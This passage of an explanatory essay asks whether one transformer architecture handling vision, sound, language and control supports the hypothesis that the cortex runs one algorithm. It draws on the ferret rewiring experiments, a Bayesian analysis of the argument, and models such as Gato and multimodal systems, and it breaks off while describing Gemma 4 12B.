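# Does one architecture for vision, sound, language and control show that the cortex runs one algorithm?

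## What do "one cortical algorithm" and "one architecture" mean?

The neocortex, or cortex, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is a few millimetres thick and makes up most of the brain's visible surface. Neuroscientists divide it into areas by function. Those at the back of the head serve vision, those at the sides serve hearing, two neighbouring strips over the top serve touch and movement, and others serve language and planning. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that all these areas run roughly the same algorithm, both to interpret incoming signals (inference) and to learn from them. If the hypothesis is true, the visual cortex differs from the motor cortex mainly in what it connects to and what it has learned.

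A single kind of neural network, the transformer, now handles text, images, sound and robot control. Some writers take this as evidence that the cortex runs one algorithm too. Others reply that transformers need enormous amounts of data and separate input processing for each kind of signal, so we can learn little about brains from them. Both sides rely on the word "same", which can mean several different things.

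### Mountcastle's proposal

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, found that cells in the touch area of the cat's cortex form columns, narrow groups that run through the thickness of the cortex and respond to similar stimuli. In a 1978 essay (in Edelman and Mountcastle's *The mindful brain*, 1982), he described the whole cortex as a collection of small local modules and proposed that the processing in these modules is qualitatively similar in every region. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". If he was right, working out the local circuit in one region would teach us something about the circuit in every other region.

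Mountcastle also distinguished his idea from the psychologist Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", roughly the view that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. Two areas may process signals in the same way and still be unable to replace each other, because each has its own connections.

The word "algorithm" came later. Jeff Hawkins, who popularized the proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004), wrote that Mountcastle had concluded that all regions share a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, an online profile, points out that Mountcastle claimed only a similar "processing" function. The correction is fair, and it matters because Mountcastle's 1978 statement of the idea does not mention learning, while the hypothesis that people now debate also covers the learning rule.

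Mountcastle and Hawkins both allow for variation. Most of the neocortex has six layers of cells, but the thickness of the layers and the shapes of the neurons vary from area to area, and the primary visual cortex of primates has extra subdivisions. Long-range wiring, both within the cortex and to the rest of the brain, follows a systematic plan that differs for each area. Uniformity is therefore a matter of degree, and we need a standard for when a difference is large enough to count against it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI (hypothetical general AI that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain), offers a usable one. If the cortex is uniform, a future scientist who understands in full mechanical detail how one area works will already be well on the way to understanding any other, rather than having to start almost afresh when moving from vision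 to language.

### The parts of a learning system

A small neural network for recognizing handwritten digits takes as input the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel picture. Each of 100 units computes a weighted sum of all 784 values and passes the result on if it is positive. Each of ten output units then computes a weighted sum of those 100 results, and the network rescales these ten sums into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. The network's architecture is the plan, set before any training, of what kinds of units and layers it has and how they connect. The architecture doesn't specify the strengths of the 79,400 connections, which are called weights and start as random numbers.

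Training needs a quantity to minimise or maximise, called the objective. Here it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. The penalty for each example is 1.61 when *p* is 0.2, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 0 when *p* is 1.

The learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes the weights. In nearly all of today's networks it is some form of gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the objective *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

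$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size η (the learning rate) and the number of units in the middle layer (here 100) are hyperparameters, which are settings that the engineer fixes before learning starts.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some patterns over others before it has seen data. The digit network has hardly any bias about space. It would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, because its architecture treats the 784 values as an unordered collection. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in the picture, so it favours patterns that involve neighbouring pixels and can appear anywhere. This bias comes from its architecture. Its weights start out random, like the digit network's, so it still has to learn what a 7 looks like.

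The pictures could be replaced with recordings of people saying the digits, each reduced to 784 measurements of air pressure, without changing the architecture, the objective or the learning algorithm. After training, the network's weights would certainly be different, however well or badly it performed.

### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translating between languages. Earlier translation networks mostly worked through a sentence one position at a time. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the new design came about because such networks had trouble linking words far apart and engineers could not spread the training over many processors at once.

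A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, the units of the sequence that the transformer reads. For English and German, Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, which were whole words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. In their standard model, each vector is a list of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the model's other parameters.

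Next comes position. The attention step described below takes no account of order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give it the same three vectors. The remedy is to add to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on where the token stands. Vaswani and colleagues built this position code from sine and cosine waves of many different lengths. For position *pos* and the pair of vector entries numbered 2*i* and 2*i*+1,

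$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

They also tried position codes that the network learned for itself, and the results were nearly identical.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With all the queries, keys and values packed into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

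$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a query or key. Take the sentence "the dog barked", with queries and keys of length 4 and values of length 2, and follow the last token. Suppose the query of "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
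| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 2) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 3) |

Each number in the third column is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and the key. Softmax raises the number *e* to each scaled score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11, to get the weights. The output for "barked" is the weighted sum of the three values, about (2.75, 2.06). Two thirds of the weight is on "dog", so the vector for "barked" includes information about what barked. In a real network, training produces the matrices that generate such queries and keys, so no programmer has to write a rule about subjects and verbs.

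The standard 2017 model runs eight of these attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. A small two-layer feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, and together they form one layer. The part of the model that processes the source sentence is a stack of six layers with the same structure but separate weights. A second stack, with one extra attention step per layer, produces the translation.

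The network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training objective is to assign a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and the learning algorithm is a refined form of the gradient descent that trains the digit network. Vaswani and colleagues trained their standard model for 100,000 steps, which took twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

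The block of attention and feed-forward steps is not specific to words. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes cutting an image into square patches and using them as tokens, so that attention relates the patches to each other. Using patches instead of individual pixels greatly reduces computation, because attention compares every token with every other and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length.

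Engineers have changed many details since 2017. Most language models have dropped the separate reading stack, and in the remaining stack each token gathers information only from itself and earlier tokens. This "decoder-only" form is still the dominant design for language models, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on how such models move data between machines. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes further changes in Llama, a widely used family of models with downloadable weights, which encodes position by rotating the queries and keys and rescales vectors with a different formula. People still call all of these models transformers. So "one architecture" is about as loose a phrase as "one cortical algorithm". A critic who rejects cortical uniformity because layer thickness varies would, by the same standard, have to deny that today's language models share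 a design.

### What can be the same across modalities

A modality is a kind of input or output signal, such as images, sound, text or motor commands. When someone reports that one architecture handles several modalities, the systems in question may share any of the following:

- the block design, here attention followed by a feed-forward step, repeated in a stack;
- the training rule, here gradient descent;
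- the objective, such as error in predicting the next token. An image network may instead learn to match labels, and a robot's network to copy recorded movements;
- the input processing, meaning the tokenizer or the encoder (a network or fixed transformation that turns the raw data of one modality into vectors for a shared network);
- the trained weights, when a single set of numbers serves every modality.

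Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that the first two, the local design and the learning rule, are common across the cortex. It allows the weights to differ, since the visual and auditory cortex have separate synapses, which on this hypothesis experience has set differently. It also allows different input processing, since the retina and the inner ear transform their signals in quite different ways before they reach the cortex. Long-range wiring may also differ, as Mountcastle allowed. Whether the objective must be the same is less settled. Byrnes considers a single algorithm compatible with different objectives in different areas, just as it is with different hyperparameters, but a stricter version of the hypothesis could require one objective throughout.

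So suppose a laboratory trains one transformer on text and another, from scratch, on sound. If both work well, it has shown a common design and a common training rule, which is all that the parallel with the cortex requires. A single network that does both jobs with one set of weights may be a greater feat of engineering, but it matches the claim of cortical uniformity no more closely. Separate tokenizers do not by themselves break the parallel, because eyes and ears are separate too, but they would weaken it if they did much of the work that the cortex does in a brain.

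Uniformity also does not imply that the cortex is a transformer. All its areas could run one algorithm that contains nothing like attention and does not learn by gradient descent.

### Uniformity and learning from scratch

A second hypothesis, learning from scratch, often accompanies the first. A system learns from scratch if it starts with no useful content and becomes useful only through experience, though its learning algorithm and wiring plan are innate. Both the digit network and the convolutional network fit this description, so learning from scratch is compatible with strong inductive bias. It is also compatible with innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem has an innate standard for good song but no instructions for producing it. A learning algorithm elsewhere in the brain finds out how to produce it by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up with the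 song that evolution favoured.

A cortex that learns from scratch could run any number of learning algorithms. Byrnes notes that a cortex with 50,000 different ones in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch. Conversely, every area could conceivably run the same algorithm while the genome supplied each with useful weights before birth, much as a company can ship copies of a network it has already trained.

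The definition is harder to apply to brains than to networks. A network's weights are random before the first step of training, but a brain has no equivalent starting point. Synapses form and disappear while waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, well before the eyes open, and the visual cortex develops abnormally if experimenters block those waves. Byrnes applies the definition to the algorithm instead of the tissue, asking whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like one that learns from scratch. That makes the question clearer, though nobody can yet write the program.

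Uniformity gives some reason to expect learning from scratch. If all areas run the same algorithm and yet one ends up handling vision and another language, the simplest explanation is that they learned from different inputs. But evidence that the cortex starts out without useful content would leave open whether it has one learning algorithm or many.

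## How does success in AI become an argument about the cortex?

The argument originally went from the cortex to AI. When Jeff Hawkins published *On Intelligence* in 2004, no single method had taught machines to see, talk and play games, so he argued from anatomy. The cortical regions for hearing, touch, movement and language look so alike that trained anatomists disagree about the differences. Hawkins concluded, like Mountcastle, that all of them probably perform the same operation. If so, an engineer who worked out that operation could use it for any sense and for movement.

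The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2013) connected the idea to a practical problem. At the time, programs for finding motorbikes in photographs rarely learned from the raw pixels. Engineers first wrote detectors for details such as handlebars and wheels, then fed the detectors' output to the learning algorithm. Vision and speech researchers each had their own hand-made "features", and language researchers relied on parsers and dictionaries of word relations. Ng complained in his slides that devising features "is difficult, time-consuming, requires expert knowledge". He then presented his "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, with a picture of an auditory cortex that had learned to see.

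Ng gives the full argument in *Neurons and the Brain*, a lecture from his online course. If the same piece of tissue can process sight, sound or touch, then maybe one learning algorithm can process all three, and engineers could look for that algorithm instead of writing a separate program for each sense. Ng later softened the claim to one algorithm or a small handful.

Hawkins and Ng based their hope for general AI on evidence about the brain. Ng's evidence came from a series of experiments on ferrets. The people who later argued in the opposite direction, from success in AI to a claim about the cortex, rely on the same experiments.

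### The rewired ferrets

Signals from the eye normally reach the primary visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Signals from the ear reach the primary auditory cortex through a different relay nearby. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected signals from the eye to the auditory relay in ferrets. They operated one day after birth, before the fibres from the thalamus had entered the part of the cortex where they end up. They destroyed one of the retina's usual targets in the midbrain and cut off the auditory relay from its normal input. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The surgeons did not alter the connections from the relay to the cortex or those within the cortex.

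Normal auditory cortex maps sound frequency along one dimension, from low to high. In the rewired animals, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the retina in its place (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, 1990). The same group's 1992 paper, which Ng cites, compared single cells. Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to an edge at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction, and so did cells in the rewired auditory cortex. But the rewired cells responded more weakly, and each responded to a larger part of the visual field.

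Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) made the most detailed comparison in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, using 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired. In normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same angle, and these groups of cells form a regular pattern with "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle turns through every orientation. To find the pattern, the researchers showed the ferrets striped gratings and measured small changes in the light reflected from the active cortex. They also injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres, to see which cells within the cortex connect to each other.

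| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of preference for an angle | High | Equally high | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the patches | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

The individual cells were as selective as those in visual cortex, but the map they formed was coarser and less regular. The local wiring had also changed, which is perhaps more striking because nobody had operated on the cortex. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the pattern of incoming activity had shaped the circuit, and that the remaining differences pointed to limits on its influence.

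A companion study by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the animals could see with their auditory cortex, which the findings above do not prove. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained ferrets to respond in one way to light and in another to sound. They then presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, and the ferrets responded as they did to light. The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe the controls in *Against cortical reorganisation*. When the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay on that side, the animals still detected the lights. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, detection of light collapsed but detection of sound did not. The ferrets could also discriminate gratings through the rewired pathway, but not gratings as fine as a normal visual pathway can resolve.

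The claim in *Neurons and the Brain* that the auditory cortex learns to see "in every single sense of the word see as we know it" is therefore too strong. Sur was more careful, telling MIT News in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'* that the environment does not write on a blank slate and that the rewired cortex has a "less graceful organization" than visual cortex. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the cortex itself, because it also receives different signals. Most of the retinal fibres that reach the rewired cortex come from a different class of cell than those that supply normal visual cortex.

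Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They note that detecting a light does not require a preference for angles, so the behaviour could come from a generic ability to detect signals that the auditory cortex already had. They quote the ferret researchers' suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". They mean this as an argument against the brain's supposed power to reorganize itself, but it does not count against cortical uniformity. Mountcastle would have predicted this result if auditory cortex could process visual input because it already ran much the same operations as visual cortex.

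The suggestion does narrow the conclusion. Both areas in the experiment are primary sensory areas, with a similar basic circuit for receiving input from the thalamus. Makin and Krakauer call it an open question whether visual input sent to the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and decisions, would have had the same effect. The ferret experiment is good evidence that two sensory areas have a great deal in common, but much weaker evidence about language or planning.

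### From AI back to the brain

By 2015 engineers had much of what Ng had hoped for. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had replaced hand-made features in image and speech recognition, and one network had learned to play Atari video games. In an essay that year, Jacob Cannell used this success as evidence about the brain.

Cannell contrasted the "evolved modularity" view, in which evolution built many specialized mental mechanisms that learning mostly adjusts, with his own "universal learning" view, in which the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. On his view, the innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial wiring plan and a small library of simple circuits. His main evidence was the ferret experiments, together with blind people who use their visual cortex to navigate by echoes and a device that lets blind people see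 crudely through signals on the tongue. He considered these findings decisive. Makin and Krakauer disagree about the blind people. They think the extra activity in the visual cortex may come from inputs that sighted people also have, turned up in the absence of vision. Cannell cited the success of deep learning as "additional indirect support", along with a 2011 study in which several learning algorithms reproduced response patterns found in sensory cortex.

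In the discussion below the essay, a critic complained that whenever an AI technique becomes fashionable, somebody announces that the brain works that way. Cannell replied that deep learning showed how a simple learning algorithm could produce complex circuits for particular tasks, and that he had not said the brain does deep learning. He also allowed that different modules of the brain might use different learning rules, as long as all of them learned. That brings his hypothesis closer to learning from scratch than to strict uniformity.

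Zhu (2020) asked directly about cortical uniformity and saw a gap in the ferret evidence. Stem cells start out alike and turn into skin or muscle depending on the signals around them. Perhaps patches of cortex do something similar, and the genome contains one ready-made response to visual input, another to sound, and so on. Any patch that received signals from the eye would then set up the visual machinery, and a rewired ferret would have a working visual area without any general learner. The coarse map in the rewired cortex might come from either a general learner with unsuitable wiring or a visual program unfolding in the wrong tissue.

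Until deep learning came along, Zhu's best guess was that recognizing images, producing speech and sensing a good move in the board game Go needed quite different and perhaps very complicated machinery. Then one general method, gradient descent on large amounts of data, reached or passed human performance in all three. Go was the biggest surprise because a strong player's feel for a position condenses a lot of strategic reasoning. Moving a single stone can change how the player judges the position, whereas recognizing a face doesn't depend on such small details.

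Zhu uses figures for AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, to answer the objection that Go programs win by searching through future moves, which has little to do with intuition. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. An earlier version of AlphaGo that did look ahead was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144, when it beat the European champion 5–0.

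Zhu argued that since a simple general method could do all this, the simplest explanation of the cortex's flexibility is that it too uses a general learning algorithm throughout. Zhu added that this inference holds only to the extent that what artificial networks do is analogous to what the cortex does.

Cannell and Zhu both argued from one *method*, at a time when transformers were not yet widely used for images. The successes they cited came from several architectures, including convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, for speech. A sceptic could fairly say that the engineers were doing the specializing. For images they chose a network with a bias towards nearby pixels, and for sound they chose one with a memory, much as evolution might have specialized each cortical area. That objection is much weaker once a single block design handles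 text, images, sound and robot control, so the later argument from one architecture is stronger than Cannell's and Zhu's.

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes uses transformers to support his step from cortical uniformity to learning from scratch. Engineers can train the same design to produce text, images, music or motor commands, so areas of cortex that run one algorithm could also have learned very different jobs. Byrnes firmly believes in uniformity, but not because of transformers.

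One of Byrnes's reasons for that is anatomical. Older parts of the cortex have about three layers and the neocortex mostly has six, with fairly continuous gradations in between. He argues that a series of small steps, each leaving something useful, could not turn one algorithm into an unrelated one but could change the settings of a single algorithm.

### Existence proof, parsimony and convergence

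Writers who bring AI into this debate make claims of very different strength, sometimes within a single paragraph.

The weakest form of the argument is an existence proof. A method that learns to see, speak and play Go answers the objection that no single algorithm could do such different jobs. This holds even if the machine is otherwise unlike the cortex and uses far more data and electricity. Byrnes needs only this argument, and Cannell fell back on it when his critic pressed him. But it doesn't show that the cortex is likely to run one algorithm, since a cortex of specialized algorithms is also possible.

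Zhu's argument from parsimony goes further. If one general learner could account for everything the cortex does, there is no need to suppose separate algorithms for vision, hearing and language. But a simpler theory doesn't make evolution more likely to produce a simpler brain, so the argument needs a biological reason why simple designs should be more common. Cannell offers one. Human primary visual cortex alone contains some 200 million neurons, and the genome is far too small to list their connections, so it has to rely on compact, reusable building instructions. Simple solutions are also easier for evolution to find. Cannell concedes that there is an opposing pressure, because an animal born with useful algorithms has a great advantage, and that he can't quantify either pressure. The genome's small size is also stronger evidence against stored skills than against a variety of learning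 rules, because a handful of different rules would take up little room.

The most ambitious claim is that engineering and evolution converged on the same kind of solution. Engineers tried many designs on many problems and ended up with a simple general learner. Evolution faced similar problems for far longer, so it probably ended up with one too. Cannell comes close to this argument when he suggests that simple architectures with general learning may be the *only* workable route to human-level AI, since evolution would then almost certainly have taken the same route.

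Two things weaken the inference. First, the engineers were not searching independently of neuroscience. Ng was recommending a single learning algorithm to them on the strength of the ferret experiments, and Cannell himself describes deep learning as the branch of machine learning that neuroscience inspired. Their settling on one design is therefore weaker evidence about the cortex than an independent discovery would be. Second, engineers had practical reasons to settle on one design. The transformer suits processors that do many identical calculations at once, and a company that uses it for everything can reuse its software and chips. Brains evolved under pressure to save energy and keep nerve fibres short, which may or may not favour uniform tissue.

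### How far should the success of AI move us?

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the cortex is uniform and learns its skills with one algorithm. Let *S* be the hypothesis that it uses several specialized algorithms, and suppose for simplicity that one of the two is true. Let *G* be the claim that a simple general learner can acquire the skills of the human cortex under the conditions in which brains work.

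If *U* is true then so is *G*, because the cortex would itself be such a learner. This holds only if *U* includes learning, since a uniform cortex could in principle get its weights from the genome. If *S* is true, *G* may be true or false. Evolution may have specialized the cortex because no general learner could do the job, or it may have done so even though one could.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of *U* for someone who has just learned that *G* is true:

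$$P(U \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(G \mid U)\,P(U) + P(G \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

Take a reader who starts out thinking that uniformity has a probability of 0.30, and who thinks that if the cortex is specialized, the chance that a general learner would be enough is 0.5. Then

$$P(U \mid G) = \frac{1 \times 0.30}{1 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.30}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. But the result depends heavily on one of them:

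| *P*(*G* given *S*) | Probability of *U* before | Probability of *U* after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A reader who always thought a general learner would probably be enough, whatever the cortex does, learns almost nothing about the cortex from AI's success. A reader who thought this very unlikely unless the cortex is uniform (the top row) should change their mind completely. This may explain why intelligent people react so differently to the same news. Zhu was in the top row's position, having believed in specialized machinery partly because a general method seemed unable to do such different things. The argument from convergence is a reason to move towards that row. If a simple general learner had been available, evolution would have found it, so a specialized cortex would suggest that none existed.

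The calculation also assumes that we know *G* is true, and we don't. We observe only that certain AI systems do well at certain tasks. In the example, the reader initially gave *G* a probability of 0.65 (0.30 from *U*, plus half of the 0.70 for *S*). Suppose the record of AI raises this to 0.80 and has no other bearing on the cortex. Since *U* cannot be true unless *G* is, the new probability of *U* is 0.80 × 0.46, or about 0.37, a modest increase from 0.30.

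A reader who settled on 0.30 after hearing about the ferrets has already used that evidence, and should not count it again after raising the figure because of AI's success.

### Where the objections bite

Some critics deny that the successful AI systems are general. Cannell's critic called "deep learning" a vague term that covers many architectures, each with hyperparameters that engineers must tune for the task. If so, an image network and a speech network are two specialized learners under one name, and their success hardly raises the probability of *G*, so the reader in the example would stay near 0.30. The spread of a single architecture removes much of this objection, but not all of it if engineers still build the input processing and choose the objective separately for each modality.

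Other critics accept that the systems are general but deny that they work under the brain's conditions. The same commenter pointed out in 2015 that the systems needed a vast collection of labelled photographs to recognize images, millions of sentence pairs to translate, and days of continuous play to master an Atari game. Cannell replied that the comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because people have already spent years training their eyes and hands before they play Atari. Another difficulty is that the networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how to change their weights by passing errors backwards through the layers. Byrnes notes that researchers widely agree that neurons can't carry out this exact procedure, although there are many proposals for how they might do something similar.

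This kind of objection has a mild version and a strong one. In the mild version, AI has shown only that a general learner is enough *given* enormous data and computing power. Someone who believes in specialized algorithms could have accepted that all along, so it barely supports uniformity. In the strong version, no simple learner could acquire human skills from what a child sees and hears. Then *G* is false, and so is *U*, as defined here. The large amounts of data and computing power that today's systems need support the mild version. They are far from establishing the strong one, because there may be general learners that need less and that nobody has invented yet.

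Finally, a critic can accept everything said about AI and still doubt that *G* would be surprising if the cortex were specialized. A computer's main processor can do anything its graphics chip can do, but manufacturers include the graphics chip because it is faster at its own job. Evolution may likewise have favoured a specialized algorithm that learns to see from fewer examples, even though a general one would eventually have learned to see too. On this view *P*(*G* given *S*) is close to 0.9, and the success of AI gives us almost no evidence about the cortex. AI research can provide some indirect evidence on whether specializing would have helped. If specialized designs learn much better than general ones when data are scarce, specialization would have had an advantage. If general designs do just as well with little data as with a lot, it is harder to see why evolution would have favoured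 it.

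## How far does one architecture reach across vision, sound, language and control?

The argument from one architecture depends on whether engineers can use one design, nearly unchanged, for very different signals. The transformer is the best test because it was introduced in 2017 as a tool for translation.

### From translation to pictures, sound and control

Vision researchers had been combining attention with convolutional networks or replacing some of the networks' parts with it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped convolutional networks altogether in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer is a standard transformer that uses image patches as tokens. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, split into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. After training on a large collection of images, the model compared very well with the best convolutional networks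 on several smaller test sets and took much less computing power to train.

Sound followed within a year. A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time along one side, pitch along the other and brightness for loudness. *AST* (2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which cuts this picture into overlapping patches of 16 by 16. A recording of *t* seconds gives

$$N = 12\left\lceil \frac{100t-16}{10} \right\rceil$$

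patches, so ten seconds of sound become 1,188 tokens. The rest of the model is the reading stack of the 2017 transformer, which the designers deliberately left unmodified. They even took its dimensions from vision. As *Synthesizer Sound Matching Using Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2024) explains, the 12 layers, 12 attention heads and vectors of 768 numbers are those of the smallest Vision Transformer. The designers also began training from weights that had already learned from images, because, according to *FlexiAST* (2023), collections of audio are usually too small for a transformer. That is less astonishing than it sounds, since they had already turned the sound into a picture. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a transformer with both a reading and a writing stack, which turns speech into text.

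Control means choosing actions one after another, such as button presses or joint movements. The Decision Transformer (2021) learned to predict the next action from a record of play, represented as a sequence of situations, actions and rewards still to be earned. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) credit this model and a similar one with showing that very generic, language-style architectures are useful for many control problems. They add that such work used the same architecture across tasks but trained new weights for each one.

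### Gato: one set of weights for hundreds of tasks

Reed and colleagues at DeepMind built Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. It has 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, a size they chose so that it could control a robot in real time. Most of its 604 training tasks were in video games and other simulated worlds. They converted words, button presses and joint torques into whole numbers in one long sequence, and image patches into vectors.

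Gato learned to predict the next item in the sequence, whether that was a word or a movement. In symbols, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

where *s*<sub>*l*</sub> is item *l* of training sequence *b*. The factor *m* is 1 if the item is text or an action and 0 if it is anything else, such as an image patch. Gato therefore had one objective for talking and moving, but it never learned to predict what it would see.

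Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the performance of an expert program for each task. Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. On the hardest level of a game about following instructions, it scored 75%, against 77% and 90% for two programs trained only on that task. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with the real robot arm about as well as a program built only for stacking.

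The team tested whether practice at one kind of task helped with another by withholding four tasks from training and then giving a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped most with swinging up a pole on a cart and with an assembly task for a simulated robot arm. Earlier training on images and text alone did not help with the pole and made the network worse at assembly, but it did help with collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, possibly because the scenes there look fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, a network that started with random weights learned better than any version with earlier training.

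Transfer was much stronger between closely related tasks. The full-sized Gato had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones when the team gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated practice. It then succeeded in 60% of its attempts on a real robot arm. A simpler program trained from scratch on the same 500 demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Cortical uniformity allows each area its own weights, so weak transfer doesn't count against it, and Gato's shared weights add little support. Reed and colleagues quote Mountcastle on the motor and sensory cortex when they discuss "single-brain" models, but two other networks in their paper, which have the same design but separate weights, are a closer parallel to separate cortical areas. They trained one only on Atari games and a smaller one only on 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The Atari network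 matched or beat the average human in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23, and the robot network succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts.

Gato has a more serious limitation as evidence. For most of the control tasks, it learned to copy the records of other programs that had already worked out what to do by trial and error. So it shows that one transformer can store and carry out hundreds of skills, but not that it could have discovered them itself. Its successor for robotics went a little further towards learning from its own attempts. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a transformer of almost the same size that handled 253 tasks with several kinds of robot arm, and whose attempts at new tasks supplied data for the next round of training.

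### Models for text, images, sound and video

By 2026 developers were routinely building models that take in text, images, sound and video together. Harwath, Raj and colleagues describe the most common design in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). A small network connects a language model trained on text to separately trained encoders for images and sound, often a Vision Transformer and Whisper.

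Alibaba's Qwen team used a version of this plan for *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), which answers in text or speech. It has three encoders, one for vision, one for sound in general and one for the direction and distance of sounds. Its shared core combines a transformer's attention layers with layers that condense everything that came before into a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. After the main training, the team made specialist copies of the model for areas such as coding, vision and audio, then trained a single model on the specialists' output. The team cites interference between modalities as one reason for not training a single model directly on a mixture of these areas.

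In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that one architecture is enough. They started with two language models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained only on text. Without changing the architecture, they added 131,072 codes for pieces of images and 4,096 for pieces of sound to the vocabulary and continued training. The models learned to predict the next code just as they had learned to predict the next piece of a word. They can now understand images and recorded speech, but they reply only in text. They do about as well as other models whose developers publish all their data and code, but specialized models are still better at visual perception and at transcribing English. The model in *LongCat-Next* (2026) treats language, vision and audio as codes in the same way and can also produce speech.

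The best-known commercial systems can't settle the question because their developers don't disclose the designs. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepts text, audio, images and video, and *OmniVChat* (2026) contrasts GPT-4o's "native" processing with an earlier chain of separate programs for transcription, text and speech. That describes the model's inputs and outputs, but not what kinds of layers it uses. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, includes a June 2026 ranking of chat models that gives the type and size of every open model but leaves both entries blank for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Calling such a system a plain transformer for every modality is therefore a guess based on what is known about open models.

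### From input to output in Gemma 4 12B

Anyone can download the weights of Google's Gemma 4 models. Most of the models use separate encoders, but the one with 12 billion parameters has none, which makes it unusually close to being one network for everything. A user might give it a 20-token written instruction, a photograph and a four-second spoken question.

A text tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries splits the instruction into tokens, and the model looks up a vector of 3,840 numbers for each one.

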